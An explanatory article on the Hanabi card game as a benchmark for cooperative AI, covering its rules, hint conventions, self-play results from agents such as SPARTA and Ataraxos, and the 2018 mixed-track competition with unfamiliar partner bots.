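# The Hanabi Challenge and its mixed track as a test of cooperative AI

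## What is Hanabi, and why was it chosen to test cooperation?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see each other's cards but not their own. It was designed by Antoine Bauza of France, came out in 2010, and won the Spiel des Jahres, the most prestigious prize for board games, in 2013. The players share one score and try to build five "fireworks" (*hanabi* in Japanese), each a run of cards in a single colour. They may talk about the cards only through a small supply of hints.

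Computer scientists have published work on Hanabi-playing programs since 2015. In February 2019, Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed the game in *The Hanabi Challenge* as a test of whether AI agents can cooperate, both with copies of themselves and with teammates they have never met. Researchers still use it. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on the game in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*.

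### Rules and scoring

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. In a game for two or three, each player holds five cards; in a game for four or five, each holds four. The team starts with eight information tokens and three lives. Players take turns, nobody may pass, and each turn consists of one of these actions:

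- **Hint.** The player spends a token, chooses a teammate, and names one colour or one rank. They must then point out every card in that teammate's hand that matches. "Your first and third cards are red" is a legal hint, but pointing to only one of two red cards is not.
- **Discard.** The player puts a card face up on the discard pile, draws a replacement and recovers one token for the team. This is illegal while the team has all eight tokens.
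- **Play.** The player lays down a card, even one they know nothing about. If it is the next card its colour needs, it joins that colour's stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile, the team loses a life, and no token comes back. Either way the player draws a new card. A 5 that completes a colour also returns a token, unless the team already has eight.

Abacusspiele's *Hanabi*, the rulebook of the German edition, permits hints such as "You have no blue cards", but the rules that Bard and colleagues set for AI research require a hint to match at least one card.

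The game ends at once if the team completes all five colours or loses its third life. Otherwise, it ends after the deck runs out and every player, including the one who drew the last card, has taken one final turn. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25.

Researchers have differed on how to score a game when the team loses its third life. Abacusspiele's published rules give the team zero, and Bard and colleagues adopted this strict scoring. Much other research, including the 2018 competition that introduced the mixed track and the recent work by Ramesh and colleagues, has used lenient scoring, which lets the team keep the points it already had. A team that loses its third life with 18 cards on the stacks scores 0 under strict scoring and 18 under lenient scoring.

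The two rules also reward different play. Suppose a team has 20 points and one life left, and the player with the last turn holds a card that will fit with probability p. Under strict scoring, playing the card gives an average of 21p points, while doing something else guarantees 20, so playing is better only if p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. Under lenient scoring, playing it can only help. Bard and colleagues expected the choice of rule to matter little among copies of one agent, which do not misread each other. Their experiments suggested that it matters considerably with unfamiliar teammates.

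### Why hints run short

A team that scores 25 can give at most 29 hints. Bard and colleagues get this number by counting the tokens available for hints. The team starts with eight. Completing a colour returns one, but completing the fifth colour ends the game, so the team can use only four of these. The other 17 have to come from discards.

The team needs to play 25 of the 50 cards, which leaves 25 it could discard to regain hint tokens. But when the deck runs out, two players still hold ten cards between them and have one turn each. They can play at most two of those cards, so at least eight surplus cards will never bring back a usable token. That leaves at most 17 useful discards. Together with the 8 starting tokens and the 4 usable tokens regained by completing stacks, they allow at most 29 hints.

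Larger teams have more cards stuck in their hands at the end, so the same count gives them fewer hints:

| Players | Cards in hand when the deck runs out | Of these, playable in the final round | Useful discards | Most hints possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 17 | 29 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 13 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 22 |

Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, a strategy page on a site for online play, has the same numbers of discards, and Lin, Ng and Chia (2023), in *Hanabi II @ Splash 2023*, a handout for a class on the game, reach the same 25 hints for three players. (A team could hint more often by discarding cards it needs, but it would pay for the extra hints in points.)

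The literal information in a hint is what the rules guarantee it to mean, plus whatever a player can work out by counting the cards in view. A player needs both the colour and the rank to identify a card completely, and a hint names only one of them. Identifying 25 cards therefore takes 50 facts, and the team has between 22 and 29 hints.

This arithmetic is not quite a proof, because one hint can cover several cards and counting fills some gaps. But one hint helps with several useful cards only when they match and are in the same hand. Some hints also have to go to cards that nobody can play yet, such as a 5 whose owner might otherwise discard the only copy. Bard and colleagues conclude that there are too few tokens to identify all 25 cards by literal information alone. Players do not always need to know both a card's color and its rank. For example, any 1 can be played at the start, so "these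 two are 1s" is usually enough to act on. Once the stacks reach different heights, one fact is usually not enough, and the team has to get more out of each hint than its literal content.

### What a hint can imply

Bard and colleagues use an example position to show how people do this. In a four-player game, it is Player 0's turn, with Player 1 next and then Player 2. Player 0 knows nothing about their own cards. The team has six tokens and all three lives.

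| | Cards |
|---|---|
| Stacks so far | green 1, white 1, yellow up to 2; red and blue empty |
| Player 1 | white 4, yellow 1, green 3, red 1 |
| Player 2 | red 5, blue 1, red 2, yellow 3 |
| Player 3 | blue 5, blue 3, blue 4, blue 2 |
| Discard pile | both green 2s |

Player 1's red 1 can be played now, and Player 0 wants Player 1 to play it, so Player 0 points out Player 1's only red card. Saying "your second and fourth cards are 1s" would be a worse hint because Player 1 would not know which of the two is useful. The yellow 1 is useless because yellow has already reached 2.

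Taken literally, the hint means only that Player 1's fourth card is red and the other three are not. Player 1 can see the only red 5 and one of the two red 2s in Player 2's hand. Player 1 can also see Player 0's hand, but the example does not show it. Leaving that hand out, the remaining red cards are three 1s, one 2, two 3s and two 4s. By counting alone, the chance that the fourth card is a red 1 is three in eight, which is far too low to risk a life on.

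Player 1 can do much better by asking why Player 0 spent a token on this card. The red 1 is the only red card that anyone can currently play. Player 1 also sees a playable blue 1 in Player 2's hand, and it would make little sense for Player 0 to point out an unplayable red card instead of that one. So Player 1 concludes that the card must be the red 1 and plays it. Bard and colleagues add that Player 1 might also infer that another card in their hand may be an unplayable 1, since Player 0 named the colour and not the rank. This is also correct, because Player 1 holds the yellow 1.

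From the same position Player 0 could get two cards played for a single token, with a move that experienced players call a finesse:

1. Player 0 tells Player 2 that their third card is a 2. Player 0 can see that it is the red 2, which does not fit yet, and can also see the red 1 in Player 1's hand.
2. Player 2 knows only that the card is a 2. Both green 2s are gone, yellow already has its 2, and red and blue have not started, so the one 2 that would fit is the white 2. By the reasoning of the previous example, Player 2 concludes that they hold it, which is false, and plans to play it. (Player 2 can also see Player 1's red 1, so a very careful player might already suspect something else.)
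3. Player 1, who moves before Player 2, sees the red 2 and sees the mistake coming. Player 0 must have seen it as well and gave the hint anyway. This is sensible only if Player 1 has the red 1 and can play it in time.
4. Player 1 has had no hint about any of their own cards, so they need some way to know which one to play. If the team understands that it should be the card drawn most recently, and the red 1 is that card, Player 1 plays it blind and it opens the red stack.
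5. Player 2 watches an unhinted red 1 come down straight after the hint about the 2. That explains what Player 0 was doing. Player 2 now has good reason to think that the card is the red 2, and plays it.

The move is efficient but fragile. If Player 1 misses the signal and discards something, Player 2 plays the red 2 onto an empty stack, and the team loses a life and one of its two red 2s. H-Group's *The Finesse*, part of a long public guide to the game by online players, therefore advises the player in the middle to respond at once, even if they have other good moves, because the team has conflicting beliefs until they do.

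Discards, like hints, can carry such meaning. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the announcement on challenge co-author Marc Bellemare's website, describes a finesse by discard in which a teammate deliberately discards a valuable red 2, and the only sensible explanation is that you hold the other one.

### Why a policy is only as good as its partners

Step 4 of the finesse depends on a convention, a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. The rules of Hanabi give the newest card no special role, so the players have to agree on how to treat it or guess that the others will treat it the same way.

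Human players have written down many conventions. In H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide*, a player's "chop" is the oldest card about which they have had no hint, and it is the card they will discard next. Teammates are supposed to hint in time if that card is important, so if nobody has, the card is probably safe to lose. Bard and colleagues make the general point that a convention determines what the absence of a signal means as well as what the signal means.

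Either of two reasonable conventions can work if both players use it, but they can clash if each player uses a different one. Lin and colleagues list two rules for deciding which card a hint refers to when it touches several. Under the first, it is always the newest of them. Under the second, it is the chop card if the hint touches that card, and the newest otherwise. Suppose a player holds, from oldest to newest, a red 1, a green 4, a blue 3, a white 4 and a red 3, with no red card on the table yet. A teammate using the chop rule says "red" to mean the red 1. If the player is using the newest-card rule, they play the red 3 and lose a life.

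In game theory, a policy is a complete rule for choosing an action from what a player has observed. A set of policies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. In a simplified version of the example, the hinter and the receiver each follow one of the two rules, and the team gets 1 point if the rules match and 0 if they do not. This game has two equilibria in which the players match, one for each rule. If the hinter comes from one and the receiver from the other, the team gets 0, even though each player is following their part of an equilibrium that scores 1.

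This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Many of AI's best-known successes came in such games, including chess, Go and two-player poker. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) give a short proof in *Zero Sum Games*. All equilibria of such a game have the same value v for the first player. Any equilibrium strategy x of the first player guarantees at least v, whatever the opponent does, and any equilibrium strategy y of the second player holds the first player to at most v. So if x meets y, the result is exactly v, even if x and y come from different equilibria, and neither side can improve on it. Each player can therefore plan their strategy independently (Farina, 2024, *Setting and equilibria*). A poker program that has found any equilibrium has a worst-case guarantee against a stranger, but a Hanabi program that has found an excellent equilibrium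 does not, because its score depends on whether its teammates are playing the same one.

Some equilibria are also bad. Bard and colleagues mention one in which nobody tries to communicate and everybody ignores what the others tell them, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. The team would score more if everyone changed together, but no player gains by changing alone, because signalling is useless when nobody listens and there is nothing to listen to when nobody signals. Hanabi's rules reduce the problem a little, since even a careless hint is literally true and an attentive player could use that much, but the hint's implied meaning can still be lost entirely.

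Programs that learn by trial and error tend to get stuck in equilibria like these. They often explore by trying one unusual action and seeing the result. But how teammates respond to a signal depends on all the other situations in which a player would send it. If a player tries a new use of a hint once, while teammates still read it the old way, it looks like a mistake, even if the team would do better by adopting it everywhere.

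### The 2019 challenge

Fifteen researchers proposed the challenge in work done at DeepMind and Google Brain, which were then separate AI laboratories under Google's parent company. They argued for Hanabi because it combines three features. The players share one goal, unlike in chess or poker. Each player lacks information that the others have. And unlike in some earlier experiments on machine communication, agents have no separate channel on which to invent a language, because every signal is also a move in the game and uses up a turn.

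"The Hanabi Challenge" argues that Hanabi brings theory of mind to the foreground. Theory of mind is the human habit of explaining and predicting what others do by thinking about their beliefs and intentions. In the paper's example, a driver comes up behind some stopped cars and infers that an unseen pedestrian is crossing the road. The paper argues that techniques for this kind of reasoning will be crucial both for playing Hanabi well and for wider collaboration, especially with people.

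Bard and colleagues' evidence comes from watching people play. Complete beginners, in their first game, hint at playable cards and confidently play cards they can only partly identify. Written guides to conventions often justify a rule by what one player will think another meant. This is plausible support for a claim about how people learn Hanabi, though the researchers concede that it is hard to quantify, and they ran no experiment on human players. It is weaker support for the claim that a program needs the same ability, because a team of identical programs can also manage with a fixed code that they all share from the start. How far the game tests anything more general is still disputed.

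The Hanabi Learning Environment, released with the paper, is free software that runs the game for other researchers' agents. Each turn, it gives an agent an observation encoded as a string of bits, and the agent returns a number representing a legal action. A turn takes about a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so agents can practise over millions of games. The package also includes miniature versions of the game for debugging, one with two colours, two cards per player, three information tokens and a single life. The code repository, Google DeepMind's *hanabi_learning_environment* (2019), also has a lower-level interface for programs that search through possible moves instead of learning.

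By default, an agent's observation includes everything that past hints have established about each card, so the agent doesn't have to remember this information as a human player would. It also includes what the hints rule out. For example, if a hint identifies only the first card as red, the observation shows that the others are not red. Bard and colleagues chose this default because human players tend to find remembering hints an uninteresting distraction, and because their learning agents struggled even when they didn't have to remember them. Researchers who want to test memory can use a minimal observation that omits this information. Even the default observation covers only literal information, and Ramesh and colleagues point out that an agent must still make its own deductions from the discard pile. The agent must also work out what a teammate meant by a hint.

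Bard and colleagues set two tasks. In self-play, the same agent fills every seat, in training or in testing, and the aim is the highest average team score. They compare this to a group of people who have agreed on their conventions in advance, and they expected self-play to be the easier task. In ad hoc team play, an agent cooperates with unfamiliar teammates, which may have been built in any way, after at most a few games to get to know them. A high self-play score is of little use here if it depends on teammates following exactly the same policy. The 2018 competition had already run two similar tests, called the "mirror track" and "mixed track", with its own teammates and lenient scoring.

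## How well do agents play with copies of themselves?

Copies of one agent share their conventions from the start, so self-play tests only how good those conventions are. Bard and colleagues proposed two training regimes. In the sample-limited regime, an agent may practise for at most 100 million turns, or about 1.5 million two-player games. In the unlimited regime, researchers may use any amount of practice and computing power but should report how much they used. For both regimes, Bard and colleagues ask researchers to test their best agent over at least 1,000 games and publish its average score and percentage of perfect games. They also ask for the learning curves of all training runs, including the bad ones.

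### The 2019 baselines

Bard and colleagues compared four hand-written bots with three agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score. The table gives average scores under strict scoring, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |
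| FireFlower (hand-written) | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | – |
| HatBot (hand-written) | – | – | – | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat (hand-written) | 19.45 (0.3%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |
| Rainbow (100 million turns) | 20.64 (2.5%) | 18.71 (0.2%) | 18.00 (0%) | 15.26 (0%) |
| Actor-critic agent (unlimited) | 22.73 (15.1%) | 20.24 (1.1%) | 21.57 (2.4%) | 16.80 (0%) |
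| Bayesian Action Decoder (unlimited) | 23.92 (58.6%) | – | – | – |

SmartBot keeps track of what everyone knows about each hand and uses this to work out what its teammates' actions mean. It can often tell that one of its cards is safe to play before a teammate uses a hint on it. In making these deductions, it assumes that every teammate is also SmartBot.

FireFlower uses conventions like those of human players, such as treating a hint as usually meaning "play this" and as referring to newer cards first. The bot considers each of its possible actions and its partner's likely replies, then picks the action that leads to the best position on average. Its creator designed it more to win perfect games than to raise its average score, and in two-player games it gets many more perfect games than SmartBot despite a lower average.

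The scoring rule can also matter among copies of one agent, where Bard and colleagues expected it to make little difference. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives average two-player scores under both rules. FireFlower beats SmartBot under lenient scoring, 23.37 to 23.09, but trails it under strict scoring, 22.56 to 22.99.

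Rainbow learns to estimate the final score that each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. It trained for about a week on one graphics processor, and the only part of its teammates' behaviour it remembers is the last action. The actor-critic agent has a longer memory and trained for 20 billion turns, 200 times as many as Rainbow. Bard and colleagues estimate that this took about 100 years of processor time, though they think the figure is too high. The actor-critic agent scored between 1.5 and 3.6 points more than Rainbow, depending on the number of players, but always scored less than the best hand-written bot.

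Further training would probably not have closed the gap. When Bard and colleagues trained 50 separate two-player actor-critic agents with the same settings, about a third scored below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving, apparently because they had settled into bad equilibria.

### How one hint can instruct four players

The best scores for three or more players came from WTFWThat, which uses a trick from mathematical hat puzzles. In these puzzles, each person sees every hat but their own and has to work out their own hat's colour from what the others announce. Cox and colleagues adapted the idea to Hanabi in 2015, and HatBot plays one of their five-player strategies.

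Each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, which makes eight actions. Number them, for instance, from 0 to 3 for playing the first to fourth card and from 4 to 7 for discarding the first to fourth card. The player giving the hint has four teammates and can tell each of them a colour or a rank, which makes eight kinds of hint. Number these as well:

| | To Ann | To Ben | To Cleo | To Dan |
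|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint a rank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hint a colour | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Every hand contains at least one colour and one rank, so all eight kinds are available whenever the team has a token. The code then works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns the best action to each teammate, using only that teammate's hand and what everyone knows. Suppose it gives Ann 2 (play the third card), Ben 5 (discard the second), Cleo 0 (play the first) and Dan 7 (discard the fourth).
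2. The hinter adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. The sum is 14, so the remainder is 6, and the hinter tells Cleo a colour.
3. Ben can see the hands of Ann, Cleo and Dan, so he can apply the same rule and find their numbers, 2, 0 and 7. These add up to 9. The only number from 0 to 7 that brings the total to a remainder of 6 is 5, because 9 + 5 = 14. Ben now knows that he should discard his second card.
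4. The others do the same. Ann sees 5, 0 and 7 and recovers 2, Cleo sees 2, 5 and 7 and recovers 0, and Dan sees 2, 5 and 0 and recovers 7.

A choice among eight hints carries only three bits of information, but it gives each of the four listeners a full three-bit instruction. Each listener already knows a different three of the four numbers in the sum, and so can work out the fourth.

The same hint misleads anyone who doesn't know the code. Suppose the hinter told Cleo, "Your third card is blue." If Cleo follows the usual human convention that a hint points to a playable card, she plays the blue card. If that card is a blue 4 and the blue stack is empty, the team loses a life, and the card she should have played stays in her hand. If Ben doesn't know the code either, he learns nothing about his own cards from the hint. Teammates who use the code will also misread Cleo's hints. If she warns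 Ben that he holds a 5, they will decode the warning into instructions she never meant to give.

WTFWThat uses a related code from the same 2015 work, in which the numbers stand for facts about each player's cards instead of recommended actions. Its average falls to 19.45 with two players, because each hint has only one listener and can no longer help several people at once. Bard and colleagues treat the two hat bots' results more as a lower bound on what perfect play could achieve than as a guide to how people play.

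### A belief that everyone can compute

The Bayesian Action Decoder, the best two-player agent in the 2019 table, invents its own conventions. A player trying to interpret a teammate's action faces a regress: what I should infer depends on what you believe, which depends on what you think I believe, and so on. Foerster and colleagues avoid this with a public belief, a set of probabilities for every hidden card based only on what all players know. Since everyone has the same public information, everyone can calculate the same public belief. A turn then has four steps:

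1. From the public belief, the shared policy chooses a complete rule for the player whose turn it is. The rule specifies an action for every set of cards that this player might be seeing. All players know the rule.
2. The player looks at the teammate's cards and takes the action that the rule specifies for them.
3. Everyone sees the action and rules out all the hands for which the rule would have led to a different one.
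4. The probabilities of the remaining hands, rescaled to add up to 1, become the new public belief.

As a simplified example, suppose the rule is "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard". Before the turn, the public belief gives that card a 30% chance of being playable. The chance rises to 100% if the player hints red, whatever the hint literally reveals about red cards, and falls to zero if the player discards.

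This also makes it easier to try out new signals. The players share the random numbers they use for exploration, so they all know which new rule they are trying and can interpret the resulting action correctly.

A two-player game has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands, too many to track exactly. The program therefore stores separate probabilities for each card and estimates the updates from a sample of hands. It averaged 24.17 points under lenient scoring, corresponding to the 23.92 in the table. Its most visible convention resembles the one in the example. A hint of "red" or "yellow" means that the partner's newest card is playable, and the partner played that card next in over 80% of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimate that players got about 40% of their information about their cards from conventions and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

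Bard and colleagues found it suggestive that the Bayesian Action Decoder, which tracks beliefs, did so much better than the other learning agents. Foerster and colleagues' own experiments show a smaller gap. Under lenient scoring, the Bayesian Action Decoder averaged 24.17 points and had perfect scores in 58.6% of its games, while an ordinary network with memory, given good card-counting probabilities as input, averaged 23.92 and had perfect scores in 47.5%. Tracking the public belief therefore seems to have added about a quarter of a point to the average score.

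### Searching during the game

Human players start from conventions and then think about the position in front of them, rather than memorising an action for every position. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) gave programs a similar ability in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*. Their method, SPARTA, takes any policy the team has agreed on, called the "blueprint", and improves on it during play.

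In the simpler version, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. The searcher first works out which hands it could be holding, ruling out any that would have led its teammates to act differently under the blueprint. Facebook AI (2019), which developed the method, called this the most difficult part of search in Hanabi. For each legal action, the searcher then samples possible hands and simulates the rest of the game many times, with everyone following the blueprint after that action. It chooses the action with the highest average score if it expects to gain more than 0.05 points over the blueprint's action, and otherwise follows the blueprint.

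Letting every player search is harder, because when one departs from the blueprint, teammates who still assume it will draw false conclusions. Lerer and colleagues tested this with two players who used SmartBot as the blueprint, each searching as if the other were not. SmartBot averages 22.99 without search, but under the worst settings this team fell to 13.69, even though the players shared a blueprint and search method and each had only a slightly wrong model of the other. With a higher threshold for leaving the blueprint, the team reached 24.18, still slightly below the 24.21 of a team with one searcher.

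The solution is for each player to repeat their teammates' searches exactly, with the same random numbers. But players can't see their own cards, so they have to repeat a partner's search for every hand the partner might have seen. At the start of a two-player game, there are nearly 10 million possible hands. SPARTA waits until later hints and plays have reduced the possibilities to a manageable number, then catches up on the searches. Players who have not caught up use the blueprint.

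The strongest two-player blueprint was the Simplified Action Decoder, a learned successor to the Bayesian Action Decoder. It averaged 24.08 points without search, 24.53 with one player searching and 24.61 with two, and its share of perfect games rose from 56% to 71% and then 75.5%. But search takes a lot of computation. With SmartBot as the blueprint, one game takes about two hours on a single processor core with one player searching and 90 hours with two.

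Lerer and colleagues also prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than 2TΔA/√N, where T is the maximum number of turns, Δ the range of possible scores, A the number of actions and N the number of simulated games per turn. This limit shrinks as N grows, but it is very loose. With 65 turns, a range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulated games per turn, it allows a loss of 650 points. Their experiments are better evidence, since search improved every blueprint they tried.

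### The best scores and the ceiling

Later work has barely raised the average two-player score. *NeurIPS Paper* (2021), an announcement from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes a search that retrains a neural network during play. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked* (2022) lists the search's score as 24.62, within the margin of error of SPARTA's 24.61.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest results. Its program, Ataraxos, learns a policy by self-play and trains a second network to predict the hidden cards. For each decision, it then runs 10,000 simulations and uses the results to adjust the policy by one further training step. All players can search this way without repeating each other's calculations, and each additional player who searched raised the average score. In five-player games, the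 average rose from 23.49 without search to 24.41 when all five players searched.

Sokota and colleagues report a new state of the art for every number of players, but they compare Ataraxos only with other learned agents. With four or five players, WTFWThat is still ahead when one player also uses SPARTA's search:

| Players | Best average | Perfect games | Agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 77.5% | Ataraxos | Sokota and colleagues |
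| 3 | 24.86 | 89.9% | Ataraxos | Sokota and colleagues |
| 4 | 24.96 | 96.4% | WTFWThat with search | Lerer and colleagues |
| 5 | 24.94 | 95.5% | WTFWThat with search | Lerer and colleagues |

Ataraxos averages 24.85 with four players. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) reports 24.91 for another learned agent, probably also with four players, since the paper compares this result with the Simplified Action Decoder's four-player score.

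No team can average a perfect 25, because some decks make that score impossible even for players who know the order of every card. Suppose the last three cards of a two-player deck are the three red 1s. When a player draws the first of them, two cards remain. The players draw those two cards after playing the red 1 and the red 2, and each player then has one final turn. That is enough for the red 3 and the red 4 but not the red 5, so the team can score at most 24. This ending occurs in about one deal in 3,900, counting all five colours, but other deck orders also rule out a perfect score.

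Lerer and colleagues note that nobody knows the highest possible average score. Foerster and colleagues give 24.9 as the best known result for players who cheat by looking at their own cards. If the maximum for two players is near that, Ataraxos is within about a quarter of a point of it. This close to the maximum, the share of perfect games distinguishes agents better than the average score does.

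### What a near-perfect team has learned

The best programs probably play better with their own copies than strong human teams do, but the evidence is imperfect. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, released 3,079 games from a site for online play. People averaged 23.37 in the two-player games and 23.25 in the three-player games, well below Ataraxos. However, Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases such records. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that the best human pairs might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games when they aim for them. SPARTA managed 75.5% while aiming for a high average. (Language models are much weaker: the best that Ramesh and colleagues tested only reached the lower quartile of human scores.)

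A near-perfect score shows that a team has an efficient set of conventions and can apply them with hidden cards and few hints. But it is poor evidence of theory of mind, since the best four- and five-player scores come from a fixed arithmetic code. Lerer and colleagues say that many consider such codes somewhat against the spirit of the game, because they don't use the literal content of hints.

Learned agents are more able to develop something like an understanding of their partners, but self-play does not require it of them either. The Bayesian Action Decoder and SPARTA both interpret actions by working out which hands would have led a teammate to choose them. This resembles human reasoning about intentions, except that the program already has the teammate's exact policy. Dizdarević and colleagues judge that significant progress on Hanabi has mostly been limited to self-play. Bard and colleagues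 saw an early sign of the difficulty of playing with different agents when they teamed SmartBot with actor-critic agents. SmartBot crashed in every game because its teammates made moves that it assumed nobody would make.

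## How does the mixed track work?

The mixed track tests an agent with partners that the organisers do not name in advance. Joseph Walton-Rivers and Piers Williams of the University of Essex organised it, together with the mirror track, for the 2018 IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games (CIG 2018) in Maastricht. The call for entries gave few details. Agents would play with "a set of unknown agents" in the mixed track and with copies of themselves in the mirror track, using unknown deck orders in both. A year later, *The 2018 Hanabi competition* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, 2019) gave the full rules and the list of partners.

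### The 2018 rules

The tested agent takes one seat, and copies of a single partner fill the rest. In a five-player game, it might sit with four copies of a bot called Piers. The agent plays one game for each combination of seven partners, four team sizes (two to five players) and 250 decks, for a total of 7,000 games.

The organisers fixed the decks in advance so no entrant could benefit from luckier cards. For a given partner, deck and team size, every entrant also sits in the same seat. The organisers removed duplicate decks but kept those that differ only by a swap of colours, because an agent may have good reason to treat colours differently, for instance by hinting at red cards first.

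Each entry is a Java program. On its turn it receives the game as seen from its seat, including the past moves and what hints have established about every card, and it returns an action. Three further rules shape what an entry can do:

- **No memory between games.** The organisers restart the agent before each game. It can adapt to a partner during a game, but it has to start again in the next one, even if the partner is the same.
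- **40 milliseconds a move.** An agent that takes longer, or attempts an illegal move, is out of the game, and the team's score stays where it was.
- **Lenient scoring.** A team that loses its third life keeps its points.

The mixed score is the plain average over all 7,000 games:

Mixed score of agent a = (1/7,000) × Σₚ Σₙ Σ_d s(a, p, n, d)

Here s(a, p, n, d) is the score when agent a plays deck d with n − 1 copies of partner p. The sums run over the seven partners, the team sizes n from 2 to 5, and the 250 decks. The winning agent's published results fit the formula, because its averages with the seven partners, which range from 3.48 to 18.71, have a mean equal to its overall score of 13.24.

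Each of the seven partners has equal weight in the mixed score, however well or badly it plays. An agent can raise its mixed score by one point by gaining seven points a game with one partner or one point a game with all seven.

For the mirror track, the partner p in the formula is a itself, so there are 250 decks at each of four team sizes, or 1,000 games. The copies may not share any memory outside the game, because they could use it to tell each other their cards. Walton-Rivers and colleagues admit that this rule is hard to enforce when all the copies run in the same program.

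### The seven partners

All seven partners are rule-based bots. Each has an ordered list of rules and on each turn follows the first one that applies. In the table, a "safe" card is certain to fit, given the literal information, and a "useless" card can no longer score.

| Partner | Rules, in order of priority | In 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Play a safe card; discard a useless card; tell the next player a random fact about a playable card; tell them a random fact about any card; discard at random | Published |
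| IGGI | Play a fully identified card that fits; play any safe card; hint at a playable card; discard a useless card; discard the oldest card | Published |
| Piers | If the deck is empty and more than one life remains, play the likeliest card; play a safe card; with more than one life, play a card that is at least 60% likely to fit; hint at a playable card; with fewer than four tokens, show a teammate that a card is dispensable; discard a useless card; discard the oldest card; hint at random; discard at random | Published |
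| VDB-paper | With more than one life, play a card that is at least 60% likely to fit, and otherwise only a safe card; discard a card that is certainly useless; hint at a playable card; hint at a useless card; give the most informative hint; discard the card most likely to be useless | Published |
| Flawed | Play a safe card; play a card that is at least 25% likely to fit; hint at random; discard a useless card; discard the oldest card; discard at random | Published |
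| Handcrafted | Hint at 5s; hint at a playable card; play a card as part of a finesse; discard a card that is at least 70% likely to be useless; discard the oldest card without a hint; discard at random; hint at random | New |
| Evolved | Play useful cards; discard cards known to be unnecessary; hint at useful cards (the organisers give no fuller list) | New |

All five published bots appear in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Internal and VDB-paper are their versions of other people's bots. Internal doesn't track which hints its teammates have already received, so it sometimes repeats one. Piers is a version of IGGI that takes more risks, including a last-ditch gamble at the end of the game that the researchers call a "hail Mary".

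Flawed is designed to play badly, but a good teammate can partly make up for its faults. It plays cards with little evidence that they are playable, even on the last life, and it spends tokens on random hints before it considers discarding. If teammates tell it which cards are playable, it plays those instead, because that is the first rule on its list.

The two new bots came from the competition's own tools. The organisers made Handcrafted with an online rule builder and describe it as a relatively competent strategy with one flaw: its only rule for playing cards is meant for finesses. They chose it as an extreme case, and it scores very poorly even when paired with copies of itself. Evolved came from an automatic search through the framework's rules, and the organisers intended it as a competent but unfamiliar partner.

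The earlier example, in which Player 0 points out Player 1's red 1, shows how literally the published bots take hints. A person would play the card, but by counting alone it has only a 37.5% chance of being playable. That is not certain enough for Internal or IGGI, and it is below the 60% that Piers and VDB-paper require, so all four would keep the card and give Player 2 a hint about a playable card. Flawed would play the red 1 and score a point, but it would also play a red 4 in the same position, because 37.5% is above its threshold and its other cards are less likely to be playable.

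### What entrants could prepare for

The organisers kept the list of partners secret during the competition. Entrants could test their agents on a website that used the competition's conditions, with new decks every half hour, but with a different set of partners. This let them check that their agents worked, but not tune them to the seven partners used in the competition.

Even so, entrants could easily guess much of the list. In *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018) trained their entry with the seven partners from the 2017 paper because the organisers had used them before. The competition included five of the seven, leaving out a bot that moves at random and Outer, a variant of Internal that remembers the hints its teammates have received.

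The eventual winner tried to work out during each game who its partners were. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, describes how it did so:

1. The agent has a list of ten possible strategies for its teammates. At the start of each game it gives most of the probability to the one that Goodman expected to play best.
2. After a teammate moves, a small neural network estimates how likely it is that each of the ten strategies was behind the move, and the agent updates its probabilities.
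3. On its own turn, the agent simulates possible continuations. In each one it draws a strategy for every teammate according to the current probabilities, and assumes that they will follow it.

Four of the ten strategies were in fact among the seven partners: IGGI, Piers, Flawed and the van den Bergh bot that the organisers call VDB-paper. (Goodman writes that other people's entries were among the partners too, but the organisers' list contains none.)

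The limit of 40 milliseconds a move made this harder. Searches like SPARTA need far more time, and Goodman's method worked best with several seconds. So he ran slow searches in advance, with up to 30 seconds a move, and trained a network on the results to judge positions quickly. In the competition, the agent searched for 30 milliseconds and kept the other ten as a safety margin.

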